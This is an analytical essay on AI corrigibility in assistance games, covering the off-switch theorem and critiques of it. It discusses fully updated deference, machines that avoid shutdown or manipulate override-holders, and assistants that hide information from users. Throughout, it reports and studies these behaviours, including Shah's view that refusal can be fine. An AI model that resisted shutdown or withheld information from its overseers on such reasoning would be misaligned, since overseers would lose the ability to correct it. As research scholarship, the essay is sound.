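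A robot that knew which features mattered to the human did better than a blindly obedient one. It obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. A robot given extra features that did not matter to the human obeyed more than it would have with the true model, and eventually did just as well. A robot missing features that did matter obeyed less than it should have, and could leave the human worse off than a blindly obedient robot would.

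A simple case shows why missing features do so much damage. Suppose a robot knows two features, and three actions score −1, 0 and +1 on both. If the human's weights add up to more than zero, the third action is best, and if they add up to less than zero, the first is. No weights make the middle action the single best choice. If the human orders it because of a third feature that the robot can't see, the robot will never follow the order, even on the first day.

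Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of including too many features, and they proposed a way for a robot to detect missing ones. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each, it works out which feature weights would make that order alone most likely, then checks whether it would have obeyed given those weights. With the right features, it nearly always would have. If it would have obeyed noticeably less often, the robot treats its model as faulty and obeys every order from then on. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

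The test does address one kind of error, though only for simulated humans, and it depends on an estimation method that ignores the robot's prior. Milli and colleagues knew of no equally simple test for the fully Bayesian robot, which is optimal in their theory.

Carey described an error that the test would miss, in which a programming mistake makes a machine record two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the machine records the same choice every time, predicts her perfectly and passes the test. Once it is free to decide for itself, it performs the bad action in every round. If the good action is shutting down, the machine will ignore shutdown commands permanently. The test can't reveal the mistake because it compares the machine's predictions with the machine's own faulty records.

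### Shutdown that depends on fewer correct parts

Carey pointed out that people need a shutdown button most when everything else has gone wrong. A button that works only if the prior, the reward function and the machine's classification of actions are all free of critical errors is a poor last resort. He did not conclude that researchers should give up on assistance games, but proposed a small, simple module that monitors for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Its code should be short enough for engineers to verify rigorously. Even if much of the machine's model is wrong, the rest of the machine should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it.

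He thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a machine within the framework of assistance games. A hard-coded switch lets the human override the machine, but in his games the faulty machine still had a reason to bypass the switch. He left the hard part, removing that reason, unsolved.

In 2023 Carey and Tom Everitt of DeepMind proved that a machine is beneficial on average if it meets three requirements, none of which concerns the machine's beliefs. It must shut down whenever the human asks. It must ensure that she asks whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue looks worse than stopping it. And stopping it must do no harm on average, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. The result covers even a machine with a bad prior, provided it meets these requirements. Such a machine is hard to build because "harm" and "worse" depend on human values that the machine may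 have wrong. Carey and Everitt wrote that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a machine reason to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a later proof that covers the off-switch game itself. It divides the machine's objective into five parts: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the reward for its task. The parts are ranked, with weights so far apart that a lower one can't outweigh a higher one. This is closer to Carey's remedy than to Russell's theorem, because the designer puts deference directly into the objective instead of expecting it to follow from uncertainty about human preferences.

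### Other assumptions

Deference can also fail when the machine's model is right. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes three assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that she loses nothing by giving feedback.

If the game has more than one round, a machine that is switched off loses its chance to help later. In Freedman and Gleave's example, the game lasts 100 rounds, and the machine can take action *a*, worth −1 to the human, or action *b*, worth +1. The machine proposes *a*, and the human tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that *a* is not worth doing. But 99 rounds remain and *b* might be good, so the machine stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes *b* in the next. Freedman and Gleave could repair this by letting the human answer "wait", so that shutdown is no longer her only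 way to reject a plan. If she still chooses shutdown, the machine has no reason to resist.

The other two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. People judge long, complicated plans badly, and a machine that accounts for this will give less weight to their answers. Asking about one small action at a time makes the answers more reliable, but it means asking constantly. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that checks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. If each question has some downside, the best policy will usually be to skip some of them.

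They took some comfort in finding that a machine that disobeyed typically paused or did something cautious, and was unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. But that comfort depends on the machine's model being right. In Carey's games, the faulty machine does exactly what the human is trying to stop.

One reader of the post similarly argued for focusing on misspecification, because a machine can cope with an irrational human if it knows exactly how she is irrational and its prior has sufficient support. Freedman agreed that errors in the machine's model of people are a severe problem and said that eliminating them "seems categorically impossible". Gleave gave the example of a machine convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are biased against admitting how plain your tastes are.

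Neth reaches the same difficulty through decision theory. He gives two reasons why a machine might not defer. The first is that it might not value learning. If a machine assigns any nonzero probability to failing to update by Bayes's rule, it does better to refuse free information in some decisions. A sophisticated machine would have reason to assign such a probability, since it is a physical system and its updating could go wrong.

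His second reason is that the human's answer might mislead. In his hotel example, with estimates from −10 to +90, deferring to a Harriet who gives the wrong answer with probability ε is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which falls below the 40 points for booking at once when ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. The more confident the machine is, the smaller the error rate that stops it asking. At an error rate of 2 percent, a machine that could hear Harriet's answer and then decide for itself would book the room whatever she said. Such a machine still has an incentive to listen to people, but Neth calls this "cold comfort".

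Whether it is sensible for the machine to override Harriet depends on whether its prior is reasonable. The case for uncertain machines began from the difficulty of writing down a correct reward function, and Neth slightly overstates the problem in presuming that a correct prior is just as hard to write down. A prior only has to give the truth enough weight, which is less demanding than naming the one correct objective, and the extra features in Milli and colleagues' simulation did no lasting harm. But a very small weight may not be enough. If the designer adds to the earlier prior, which ran from +10 to +60, a 1 percent chance that the room is worth its true value of −30, asking Harriet gains the machine 0.01 × 30, or 0.3 points. That is less than the 1 point it loses by waiting, so it still books the room. The machine would ask only if its prior gave the true value a probability above one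 in thirty.

### Have the proponents replied?

This calculation helps explain why Russell's 2022 claim of nonnegative value depends on the "support and bias" of the robot's prior. Support means that the prior does not rule out the truth. He does not define bias, but presumably the prior must also not lean too far from the truth. By including this condition, Russell admits that the guarantee can fail in the way Carey described.

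Neither of Russell's 2022 essays explains how to meet the condition or what the machine will do if it isn't met. In the longer one, he lists how to formulate the machine's initial uncertainty about human preferences as a key research question, so he treats the choice of prior as unsolved. In the shorter one, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he repeats the condition without raising that question. *Human Compatible* is more helpful, since Russell at least advises designers to keep the prior broad.

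The essays are even weaker on shutdown. Russell's claim of a "nonnegative incentive" still holds when the prior is bad, but in both essays he then says, without stating any condition, that in general the robot "will defer to human control actions". Yet Carey's faulty machine does not defer, and neither does the machine that books Harriet's hotel.

Hadfield-Menell came closest to an answer in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021). Filan worried that a machine that weighs each command before obeying might be brittle if it was wrong about what he wanted. Hadfield-Menell cited the experiments on obedience, in which a robot with missing features can end up "confidently wrong". He would let the machine weigh commands if its designers have good reason to think they have identified the relevant features, as perhaps in a self-driving car. Otherwise he would have it generally defer, at least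 for a long initial period. His account of the problem is clear and his rule is sensible, but the rule relies on the designers' confidence in their model, and a designer who has made Carey's sign error may be fully confident.

He also described "inverse reward design", a method he had developed with Russell and others for making a machine uncertain in the right places. The machine treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the settings where they tested it. Suppose they tested a robot on dirt paths and grass, and it is later sent to Hawaii, where it encounters lava. The designers had no reason to think about lava, so the robot should not rely on what its reward function implies about it.

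This only partly meets the condition on the prior. The robot has to recognize lava as new, which it could not do if its software recorded lava as dirt. Uncertainty alone also does not keep the robot off the lava, because unfamiliar terrain could as easily be good as bad, so Hadfield-Menell's robot also has to plan for bad cases, and its designers have to tell it what to do when it is unsure. A robot that gives special weight to bad cases no longer simply maximizes expected value, so the off-switch theorem does not automatically apply to it.

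Hadfield-Menell claimed less for the approach than Russell's essays do. He told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that designing a current system as the solution to one would "not meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own" (x-risk is the risk of a catastrophe for humanity). His reason was that current methods can't track the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need.

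Russell and his original co-authors appear never to have published a direct reply to Carey, though Russell did co-write a paper that cites him, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). The paper mentions "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" in a single clause, as having relaxed the assumption that human and machine share exactly the same payoff. The description is fair, since a machine with a sign error in effect pursues a different payoff. The paper describes Carey's later work with Everitt at more length, but it keeps the shared payoff in its own model and studies the effects of private information, so it does not address his objection.

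Gleave offered a possible explanation for the silence. He wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors never believed their framework solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. If so, they had nothing to rebut, though a student could not have known this from the "if and only if" in Russell and Norvig's textbook. Rohin Shah, who had argued for the advantages of assistance games in a 2020 paper, went further in a comment on the same post, writing that optimal policies for both assistance games and ordinary reward learning would tend to avoid shutdown. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still cited Carey for the point that a machine with a wrong prior can remain incorrigible inside the framework meant to prevent it.

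The proponents therefore conceded this objection early. Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a robot with a wrong model can disobey when it should not, and Russell discussed priors that exclude the truth in his 2019 book. The proponents have answered only narrower parts of the objection. They can detect missing features in a simulation, and they can make a robot doubt its reward function in settings that its designers never tested. They have no general way to ensure that a prior is good enough, and in his 2022 summaries Russell still promises deference without saying that it depends on a good enough prior.

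## Does the machine stop deferring once it knows more than the human?

A machine may stop deferring to people even if its model of them is sound. It may have learned all it expects to learn about what they want, so asking them is no longer worthwhile. Or it may observe facts about the world that they can't, such as whether a piece of code will run on their computer. Critics outside the research program raised the first problem, and Russell disputes it, but he helped prove the results about the second.

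### Learning first, then acting

The problem about preferences is called "fully updated deference". Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI set it out in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment.

Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to Harriet wanting paperclips and wanting staples. What it makes is worth 10 to her if it chooses correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If she switches it off and carries on alone, she works less efficiently but knows what she wants, and the result is worth 6. The machine could also avoid being switched off, find out what she wants at a loss of 1, and then make it.

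| Machine's choice | Harriet wants paperclips | Harriet wants staples | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips now | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Let Harriet switch it off | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out, then act | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The argument that uncertainty makes a machine accept shutdown compares only the first two rows. Harriet is a worse producer than the machine, but she does better alone than the machine does by guessing what she wants. Her advantage over a guess grows with the number of things she might want. With ten equally likely possibilities, a guess is worth only 1, and the machine would accept shutdown even if Harriet could achieve only 2 alone. Arbital adds the condition that no compromise serves every possibility well. If a mixture of paperclips and staples were worth 7 to her either way, the machine would make the mixture instead of accepting shutdown.

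This argument fails because, in the third row, avoiding shutdown is worth 3 more than accepting it. Avoiding shutdown can be the better choice even if the machine doesn't become certain. If its investigation identified the right product with probability p, avoiding shutdown would be worth 10p − 1, which exceeds the 6 from accepting it whenever p is above 70 percent.

Wide uncertainty can still protect Harriet if learning reduces the payoff enough. Suppose each yes-or-no question lowers the payoff by 1. Sixteen equally likely possibilities would take four questions, so resisting would be worth 6 and the machine would be indifferent between resisting and deferring. But the questions matter less when the machine can do more with the answer. If the right product were worth 1,000 and Harriet could achieve 600 alone, four questions would hardly affect the comparison.

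The machine in the table resists shutdown at the start, while it is still completely unsure what Harriet wants, because it foresees that it will learn and being off would prevent it from using what it learns. This directly challenges the textbook's claim that a machine uncertain about the human objective has a positive incentive to accept shutdown.

It does not contradict the off-switch theorem, because the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed omits the third row, in which the robot avoids the switch and learns by other means. Freedman and Gleave give a small example of what happens when the game continues. Their machine, which plays for 100 rounds, stays on after a shutdown command because it may still find something useful to do.

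In the table, Harriet does better if the machine resists shutdown, since she gets 9 instead of 6. The danger is that the table may be wrong. If she wants rubber bands, and the machine has never considered them, it will investigate, settle on paperclips or staples, and leave her with −1, when shutdown would still have given her 6.

One repair Yudkowsky considered was to make the machine believe that it can't find out which possibility is true. But the machine accepts shutdown only because it believes that Harriet will act on her real preferences once it is off. If her behaviour reflects her preferences, the machine can learn them by watching her, and if her behaviour doesn't reflect them, the machine has no reason to defer to her. A machine that can never resolve its uncertainty will eventually average over the possibilities and act as if it had one fixed goal.

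Planning to correct the machine's prior later would not help either, because the machine would have the same reason to resist that correction. Yudkowsky thought a real solution would need a machine that can believe its own conclusions will be wrong even after it has taken all the evidence into account, including the fact that people are trying to stop it. He compared this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. He offered the idea only as a direction for research.

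### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

The two men argued about this in October 2022, in comments that the blogger Scott Alexander published on his explanation of Yudkowsky's entry. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Alexander 2022) distinguished two ways to succeed at alignment. One is to build a "sovereign" AI, which is so good that nobody ever needs to stop it. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which people can stop and redirect when it goes wrong. Alexander expected nobody to build a sovereign on the first attempt or even the thousandth.

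To illustrate the problem, Alexander imagined an AI that has learned to care about people's favourite colour but otherwise wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Its makers tell it to let them switch it off because they know their favourite colour and the AI doesn't. The AI asks them what the colour is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

Russell replied that this misunderstood his proposal, and that absolute certainty about something false "should never happen". For a machine to be sure of something so bad, its designers would have to give it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of a few colours and every other preference has probability zero. In an assistance game, the machine starts from a weak prior and acts cautiously, asks permission and observes more while it gradually converges.

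He is right that the example rests on a prior that rules out the truth. But "should never happen" describes what designers ought to achieve, and Carey's scenarios show how an ordinary programming error can stop them from achieving it.

Yudkowsky also denied that the argument needs certainty. A machine stops looking for evidence once it expects the search to lose more than it gains. In the paperclip example, suppose the machine thinks it 90 percent likely that Harriet wants paperclips. Making them at once has an expected value of 9. So does checking first, which subtracts 1 but removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 10. If the machine grows slightly more confident, it will stop asking, although it may still be wrong nearly one time in ten. Both choices beat the 6 it expects from shutdown. So even if a machine's uncertainty about people is permanent, as Russell has since called it, the machine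 can act on its best guess and refuse to be stopped.

Russell's most technical reply applied the off-switch theorem to the new option, "do nothing, keep observing". This option is itself an action, so the machine can announce it and let the human decide. Unless the machine already knows what she will say, it does better to ask. Russell could imagine a human objecting, for example because the machine was using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, but he asked what the issue was if the action was "absolutely guaranteed to be harmless".

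This reply is correct within the off-switch game, and it shows where the two sides disagree. In the table, staying on is worth 9 whatever Harriet wants and shutdown is worth 6, so the machine is certain that a well-informed Harriet would let it continue. It therefore estimates that asking her and ignoring her are equally good. The theorem allows this tie, but any small loss from asking, or any chance that she will answer wrongly, makes ignoring her the better choice.

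Russell added that the argument for resistance fails whenever the action is not guaranteed to be harmless. That holds only if the human never errs. Suppose she answers wrongly one time in ten, switching off is worth 6 to her, and staying on is worth 9 but has a probability p of being worth 0 instead. Staying on without asking is then worth 9 − 9p, while asking is worth 8.7 − 3.3p, so the machine asks only if p is greater than one in nineteen, or about 5 percent. The guarantee is also the machine's own judgment, and Yudkowsky worries about a machine that is mistakenly sure it is harmless.

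Russell also defended priors that exclude the true goal but include one close to it. He argued that if the machine pursues a goal 0.1 percent different from the real one, and people get at least 99.9 percent of what the real one would have given them, they are probably still far better off than if they had worked unaided. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule now known would arrive at a goal so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

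Neither of them showed how large the loss from a small mistake would be. That loss depends on how the things people value combine. Suppose Harriet's welfare depends on ten goods, and the machine has 100 units of effort to divide among them, but its model leaves out one, privacy. The best division gives 10 units to each good. The machine gives about 11.1 to each of the nine in its model and none to privacy.

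- If her welfare is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, the best division is worth 31.6 and the machine's is worth 30. She gets 95 percent of the best possible result.
- If her welfare is the product of the ten amounts, so that she can't do without any of the goods, the machine's division is worth 0.

Russell assumes the favourable case in his figure, because he measures the size of the mistake by how little harm it does. Yudkowsky assumes the unfavourable case. Choosing between them requires knowing how much of human welfare is like the sum and how much is like the product.

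The last disagreement was about whether learning preferences makes any progress. Alexander had suggested that writing down a rule for learning human values, when you can't write down the values themselves, only moves the problem up a level. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do it in their head, but writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is a real advance.

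Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that a perfect rule would produce a perfect sovereign, which still wouldn't let anyone shut it down. If its makers had missed a line of code, it wouldn't let them add it. He counted the rule as progress towards a good sovereign, but not towards a machine that people can correct.

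### Can the model be wrong beyond correction?

Alexander declined to judge between two people who knew so much more than he did. He suggested that their crux was whether the machine could end up with an "uncorrectably wrong" model of what people want. If it couldn't, everything Russell wrote made sense, and if it could, everything Yudkowsky wrote did. The exchange stopped there. (They had also disagreed about whether anyone knows how to build such a machine, a doubt that Russell accepted only for deep learning.)

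This is nearly right, but Yudkowsky's claim that the machine will stop accepting shutdown doesn't depend on its model being wrong. A machine with a perfect model also stops accepting shutdown, but then it does no harm. The danger comes from a wrong model, and people need the off switch because they can't tell from outside whether the model they have built is wrong. Small games have already shown that a model can be wrong in a way that can't be corrected. Nobody has shown that this must happen to a broad prior, or how a designer could be sure of avoiding it.

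Rohin Shah openly accepted that an assistant with a correct model might refuse to be switched off, and thought this "totally fine". Parents who care about their toddler don't grant its wish when it rages that it wants them dead. He was equally untroubled that such an assistant would eventually pursue one fixed goal. People fear fixed goals because they expect to write down the wrong one, and this machine would take great care to get it right. If it had a billion years to use the answer, it would be worth spending a thousand of them to learn a single fact about human preferences, provided the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything the machine did afterwards.

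The calculation is a fair answer to the example of the 90 percent machine, which stopped asking so early because its stakes were low. It doesn't help if the machine has the wrong model of how behaviour reveals preferences. Shah said that nobody knows how to specify this model correctly, and he counted it against assistance games that their safety margins might be very narrow. A slightly wrong model might yield a slightly wrong goal, and that might be enough for catastrophe. He wasn't sure that it would be, because people give a great deal of evidence that they don't want to be murdered, and a machine would have to misread all of it. Another researcher replied that a machine nobody can switch off has even less margin. Shah agreed, and said this was part of what had worried him.

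In the example with Harriet, a machine that resists shutdown brings her 9 if its possibilities include what she wants and −1 if they don't, while shutdown brings her 6. She should prefer a machine that resists only if she is more than 70 percent sure of its model. If a wrong model would bring her −1,000 instead of −1, she needs to be about 99.7 percent sure. In Shah's toddler example, everyone already knows whose judgment is better, but with a new machine people would still be trying to find that out.

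One researcher asked why anyone would put a prior capable of learning human preferences straight into a superintelligent agent. Designers could let the prior learn first and inspect what it had learned before giving it any power. That would restore a human check between learning and acting, but only if people could understand what they were inspecting.

A machine that had finished learning might also avoid shutdown without hurting anyone. *The Veto Variable* examines a machine that correctly values human welfare and treats its goal as settled. Such a machine has no reason to destroy humanity, but it has a reason to manage the few people who hold the override. If 80 people out of 8 billion hold it, and the goal adds up everyone's welfare, then even wrecking all 80 lives counts for only one part in a hundred million. The incentive weakens if the machine expects oversight to correct its errors,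 but a fully updated machine no longer expects this.

### When the machine sees more

A machine can know more than Harriet about the world while knowing less about what she wants. Garber and colleagues built a version of the off-switch game for this situation. Chance picks a state of the world. Harriet and the machine each see only part of it, and neither necessarily knows what the other has seen. The machine then has the same three choices as before. Both players receive the same payoff and know the rules, and asking carries no penalty.

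In their main example, Harriet wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the machine knows which. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code is worth the following:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
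| Harriet has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (her computer crashes) |
| Harriet has version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks first. With version 1.0, Harriet faces an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she says no. With version 2.0, the average is +2, so she says yes. Over the four equally likely cases the pair earn 0, 0, −1 and 5, which averages 1.

They can do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Harriet knows this policy, so when the machine asks, she can infer that the code is modern. She refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has version 2.0. The payoffs in the four cases are now 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 1.75, and no other pair of policies has a higher average.

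All of the gain comes from the case where Harriet has version 1.0 and the code is legacy. The code would work, but she can't see that, so she would stop the machine if it asked her. A machine that shares her goals exactly, and is unsure whether its action is good, therefore does best by not letting a perfectly rational human switch it off. That was impossible in the original game, because the human knew everything that mattered.

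If the machine in this example can tell Harriet which kind of code it has written, it can always defer, and she will run the code only when it suits her computer. The average then rises to 2. It also rises to 2 if she instead tells the machine her version and it decides alone. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that some optimal arrangement has the machine always defer if it can pass on everything it has seen, and that some optimal arrangement has it never defer if the human can pass on everything she has seen. The same results hold without messages when one player already knows everything useful that the other knows.

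In another version of the example, giving the human more information makes the machine defer less. Harriet may have version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code may be type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If Harriet can see only the first digit of her version number, the machine should always ask. She agrees when she has 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. Once she can see the whole number, the machine should run type A without asking and ask only about type B. She then knows that a question means type B, so she can refuse if she has 1.0 and agree if she has 1.1 or 2.0. The average rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the machine still always asked.

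Running type A without asking would have been a mistake before, with an average of only 5/6. It is worthwhile now because Harriet can make good use of what she learns from a question. In these games, asking lets the human decide and also signals what the machine has seen. When a better signal becomes available, the best policy may involve asking less.

Garber and colleagues found the same reversal in other cases. The machine can defer less when it has less information, and also when it is given a limited way to send messages. Information can have similar effects even when the human ignores the signal and decides only from what she sees. They left open how often such cases arise outside examples constructed to show the effect.

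### Controlling what the human sees

Harriet's veto is only as good as the information she bases it on. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, again including Russell, asked whether an assistant that shares her goals would ever reduce that information. They define interference as an action that leaves the human with less information than another available action with the same effect on everything else.

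Sometimes such an assistant gives the human more information instead. Suppose it installs some software on a machine where error messages are off, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without messages, Harriet does best not to run the experiment, and gets 0. If the assistant turns messages on, she can run it only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that optimal play never requires an assistant to interfere if it has nothing private to communicate.

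But an assistant that does have private information may need to hide things from the human. In the paper's example, the human asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other programs but can't tell her. If four versions are available and only one will work, she has to guess when the assistant shows her all four. If it hides the three that won't work, she picks the right one, even if she doesn't know it hid anything.

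Whether this counts as hiding information depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it always removes versions that won't work, she learns more from the short list than she would from the long one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy. Their proof assumes that the human and the assistant have settled on the best pair of policies together. Real users and their software have not done this.

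The paper identifies two other reasons for an assistant to interfere with what the human sees. One is to learn her preferences. If she is choosing between two computers built around ordinary processors, her choice won't reveal whether she would prefer one built around graphics chips. The assistant can find out by making one of them look like a graphics machine and watching which she picks. It uses the answer later when it chooses for her.

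An assistant may also withhold information to prevent mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is better by either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and a person is more likely to choose wrongly when the difference looks small. A full manual gives the exact difference. A short summary shows only which option is better, so she treats the difference as the average, 4. Under a standard model of human error, she gains about 3.86 on average with the manual and about 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

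In simulations with five products, the more private information the assistant had, the more it gained by hiding products. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, which amounts to making the choice for her.

Free and perfect communication in both directions removes the need to interfere in the first two cases, but Emmons and colleagues note that communication takes time and that people may misunderstand it. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, only with more uncertainty. They also say that real assistants might interfere for a mixture of good and bad reasons, and suggest that designers let users see when this happens and override it. However, users need the information that the assistant may be withholding to judge those reasons.

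### Deference as a goal of its own

If a machine defers because it is uncertain what the human wants, learning more can weaken its deference. The ranked objective that Nayebi proposed in 2025 avoids this. Its first part gives the machine +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. This reward doesn't depend on how much the machine knows, so a machine that knows exactly what the human wants still waits.

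Nayebi motivates the design with a proof about environments in which a machine can shut down, tamper with its own reward, and reach catastrophes that the reward wrongly counts as good. The proof shows that no single reward function makes the machine satisfy all the conditions for corrigibility across all such environments.

He applies his own design to the game of Garber and colleagues and proves that, in a single round, his machine always waits, whatever the two players have seen. In the file-deletion example, a machine that always waits and says nothing earns an average of 1 instead of 1.75, so guaranteeing deference loses 0.75. His version of the game also lets the machine send messages, but not false ones. If it tells Harriet which kind of code it has written, the pair earn 2 and the guarantee loses nothing. The loss therefore depends on how much the machine can explain and how much the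 human can follow.

The guarantee gives less assurance that people benefit. Nayebi proves that a corrigible machine can be harmful and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To guarantee benefit as well as corrigibility, he adopts two of Carey and Everitt's requirements, that the human be vigilant and that shutdown be safe.

His extension to many rounds is much weaker than it first appears. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights on the parts of the objective, where γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains if the reward comes one round later. The smallest margin is no bigger than the weight on low impact, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below one-ninth. A machine with such a low γ gives little weight to future rewards, but fully updated deference arises because a machine looks ahead.

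Nayebi's machine also depends on correct specification. Its designers have to define waiting, truthfulness and a working switch, and the machine has to learn to recognize them accurately. That is a smaller task than describing everything people want, and Nayebi presents it as an ordinary machine learning problem. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that a machine with a partly learned goal usually serves that goal better by avoiding further changes to it, and proposes a way to construct goals that give the machine no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. Both proposals treat correctability as something designers must build in, as Yudkowsky thought they would have to.

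### Is publishing these results a concession?

Researchers often relax the assumptions of their own theorems, and Russell and his co-authors do not describe doing so as a retreat. Garber and colleagues present the original game as a guide towards solving the shutdown problem, with one major limitation that they set out to remove. In their examples, the machine avoids shutdown because that is best for the human, as measured by the payoff that human and machine share. A defender of assistance games could fairly call this behaviour a success.

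Garber and colleagues do not rely on that defence. They point out that the payoff in the game may not capture everything the human cares about, in which case a machine that avoids shutdown to maximize it may be a cause for concern. They conclude that designers must trade off the payoff against the machine's incentive to defer. The 2016 result was attractive because it required no such trade-off, since a machine that did its best for a rational human would also let her switch it off. By the definitions used here, this narrows the earlier claim. An uncertain machine has reason to defer to a rational human if she already knows everything useful that it knows or if it can tell her the rest, but otherwise it may not.

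The narrowing is new. *Human Compatible* acknowledged that a machine will defer less to people who make mistakes, but in these games the human makes none. The narrowing matters most for the machines the program was meant for, because a machine far more capable than people will usually have seen things people haven't and could not easily explain them all.

Russell has conceded much less on fully updated deference. In 2022 he called the argument a misunderstanding, and his reasons for rejecting it still hold for a machine whose prior is broad enough and whose human seldom errs. His 2024 paper with Garber and colleagues listed games with many rounds as future work, and cited Yudkowsky's entry for the new incentives to avoid shutdown that might arise in them. Because the paper has six authors, the citation is weak evidence that Russell changed his mind, but it shows that his group regards the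 question as open. The objection therefore remains disputed.

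## Does the approach need a correct model of human irrationality?

A machine that defers to people has to judge how often they decide wrongly. In Russell's original hotel example, the room is worth anything from −40 to +60 to Harriet. Suppose the machine believes that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the room is worth. In the 60 percent of cases where she would like it, at +30 on average, she now approves the booking with probability 1 − e. In the other 40 percent, at −20 on average, she approves it by mistake with probability e. Deferring is therefore worth

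0.6 × (1 − e) × 30 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 18 − 26e

Booking without asking is still worth 10, so the machine overrides Harriet once it believes that e exceeds 8/26, or about 31 percent.

The machine acts on its estimate of Harriet's error rate, which may be wrong. If she never errs but the machine thinks she errs 35 percent of the time, it books the room without asking, and she gets 10 on average instead of 18. If she errs 40 percent of the time but the machine thinks she never does, it asks, and she gets 7.6 on average instead of 10. Critics object that the approach therefore depends on a correct account of human error, and that nobody has one.

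### Boltzmann rationality

Most researchers who infer preferences from behaviour assume that people choose noisily. In the usual model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that someone picks an option grows exponentially with its value to them:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value)

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best one.

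Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this model in the off-switch paper to study a human who makes mistakes. They wrote β the other way up, so that a larger β means more noise. If the machine proposes an action worth U, the human lets it go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

With β at 10, Harriet approves a room worth +10 to her 73 percent of the time, and one worth +30 about 95 percent of the time. She makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. Over the whole range she is wrong about 14 percent of the time, and deferring to her is worth 16.5. If she made the same number of mistakes regardless of the stakes, deferring would be worth 14.4. The machine keeps deferring until her overall error rate reaches about 36 percent, compared with 31 percent if her mistakes didn't depend on the stakes.

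For a machine whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula:

incentive to defer = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope shows how much more likely the human is to approve an action as it becomes better for her. A correction is a decision that overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the value her judgment adds, and the second is the value that would be lost if she made her corrections at random. Deferring to her is better when the machine is very unsure and her choices closely match her interests.

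Designers might try to offset human error by making the machine less certain. In the paper's simulations, this strengthened its incentive to defer, but more uncertainty than the evidence warranted also made the machine less useful. The loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from.

Errors in the Boltzmann model are random, but many human errors are systematic. If Harriet forgets about street noise every time she books a cheap room, an observer who assumes random errors will conclude that she doesn't mind noise, and will become more confident of this with each booking.

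### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

The natural remedy is for the machine to learn people's errors along with their preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone does not provide enough information to do this.

Suppose Harriet turns down every expensive hotel. She may dislike paying for comfort and decide well, or she may love expensive hotels and reliably do the opposite of what would satisfy her. Both explanations predict every choice she will ever make, so watching her for longer will not show which is right.

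Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her rationality and bias. They assumed the observer knew what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the observed behaviour.

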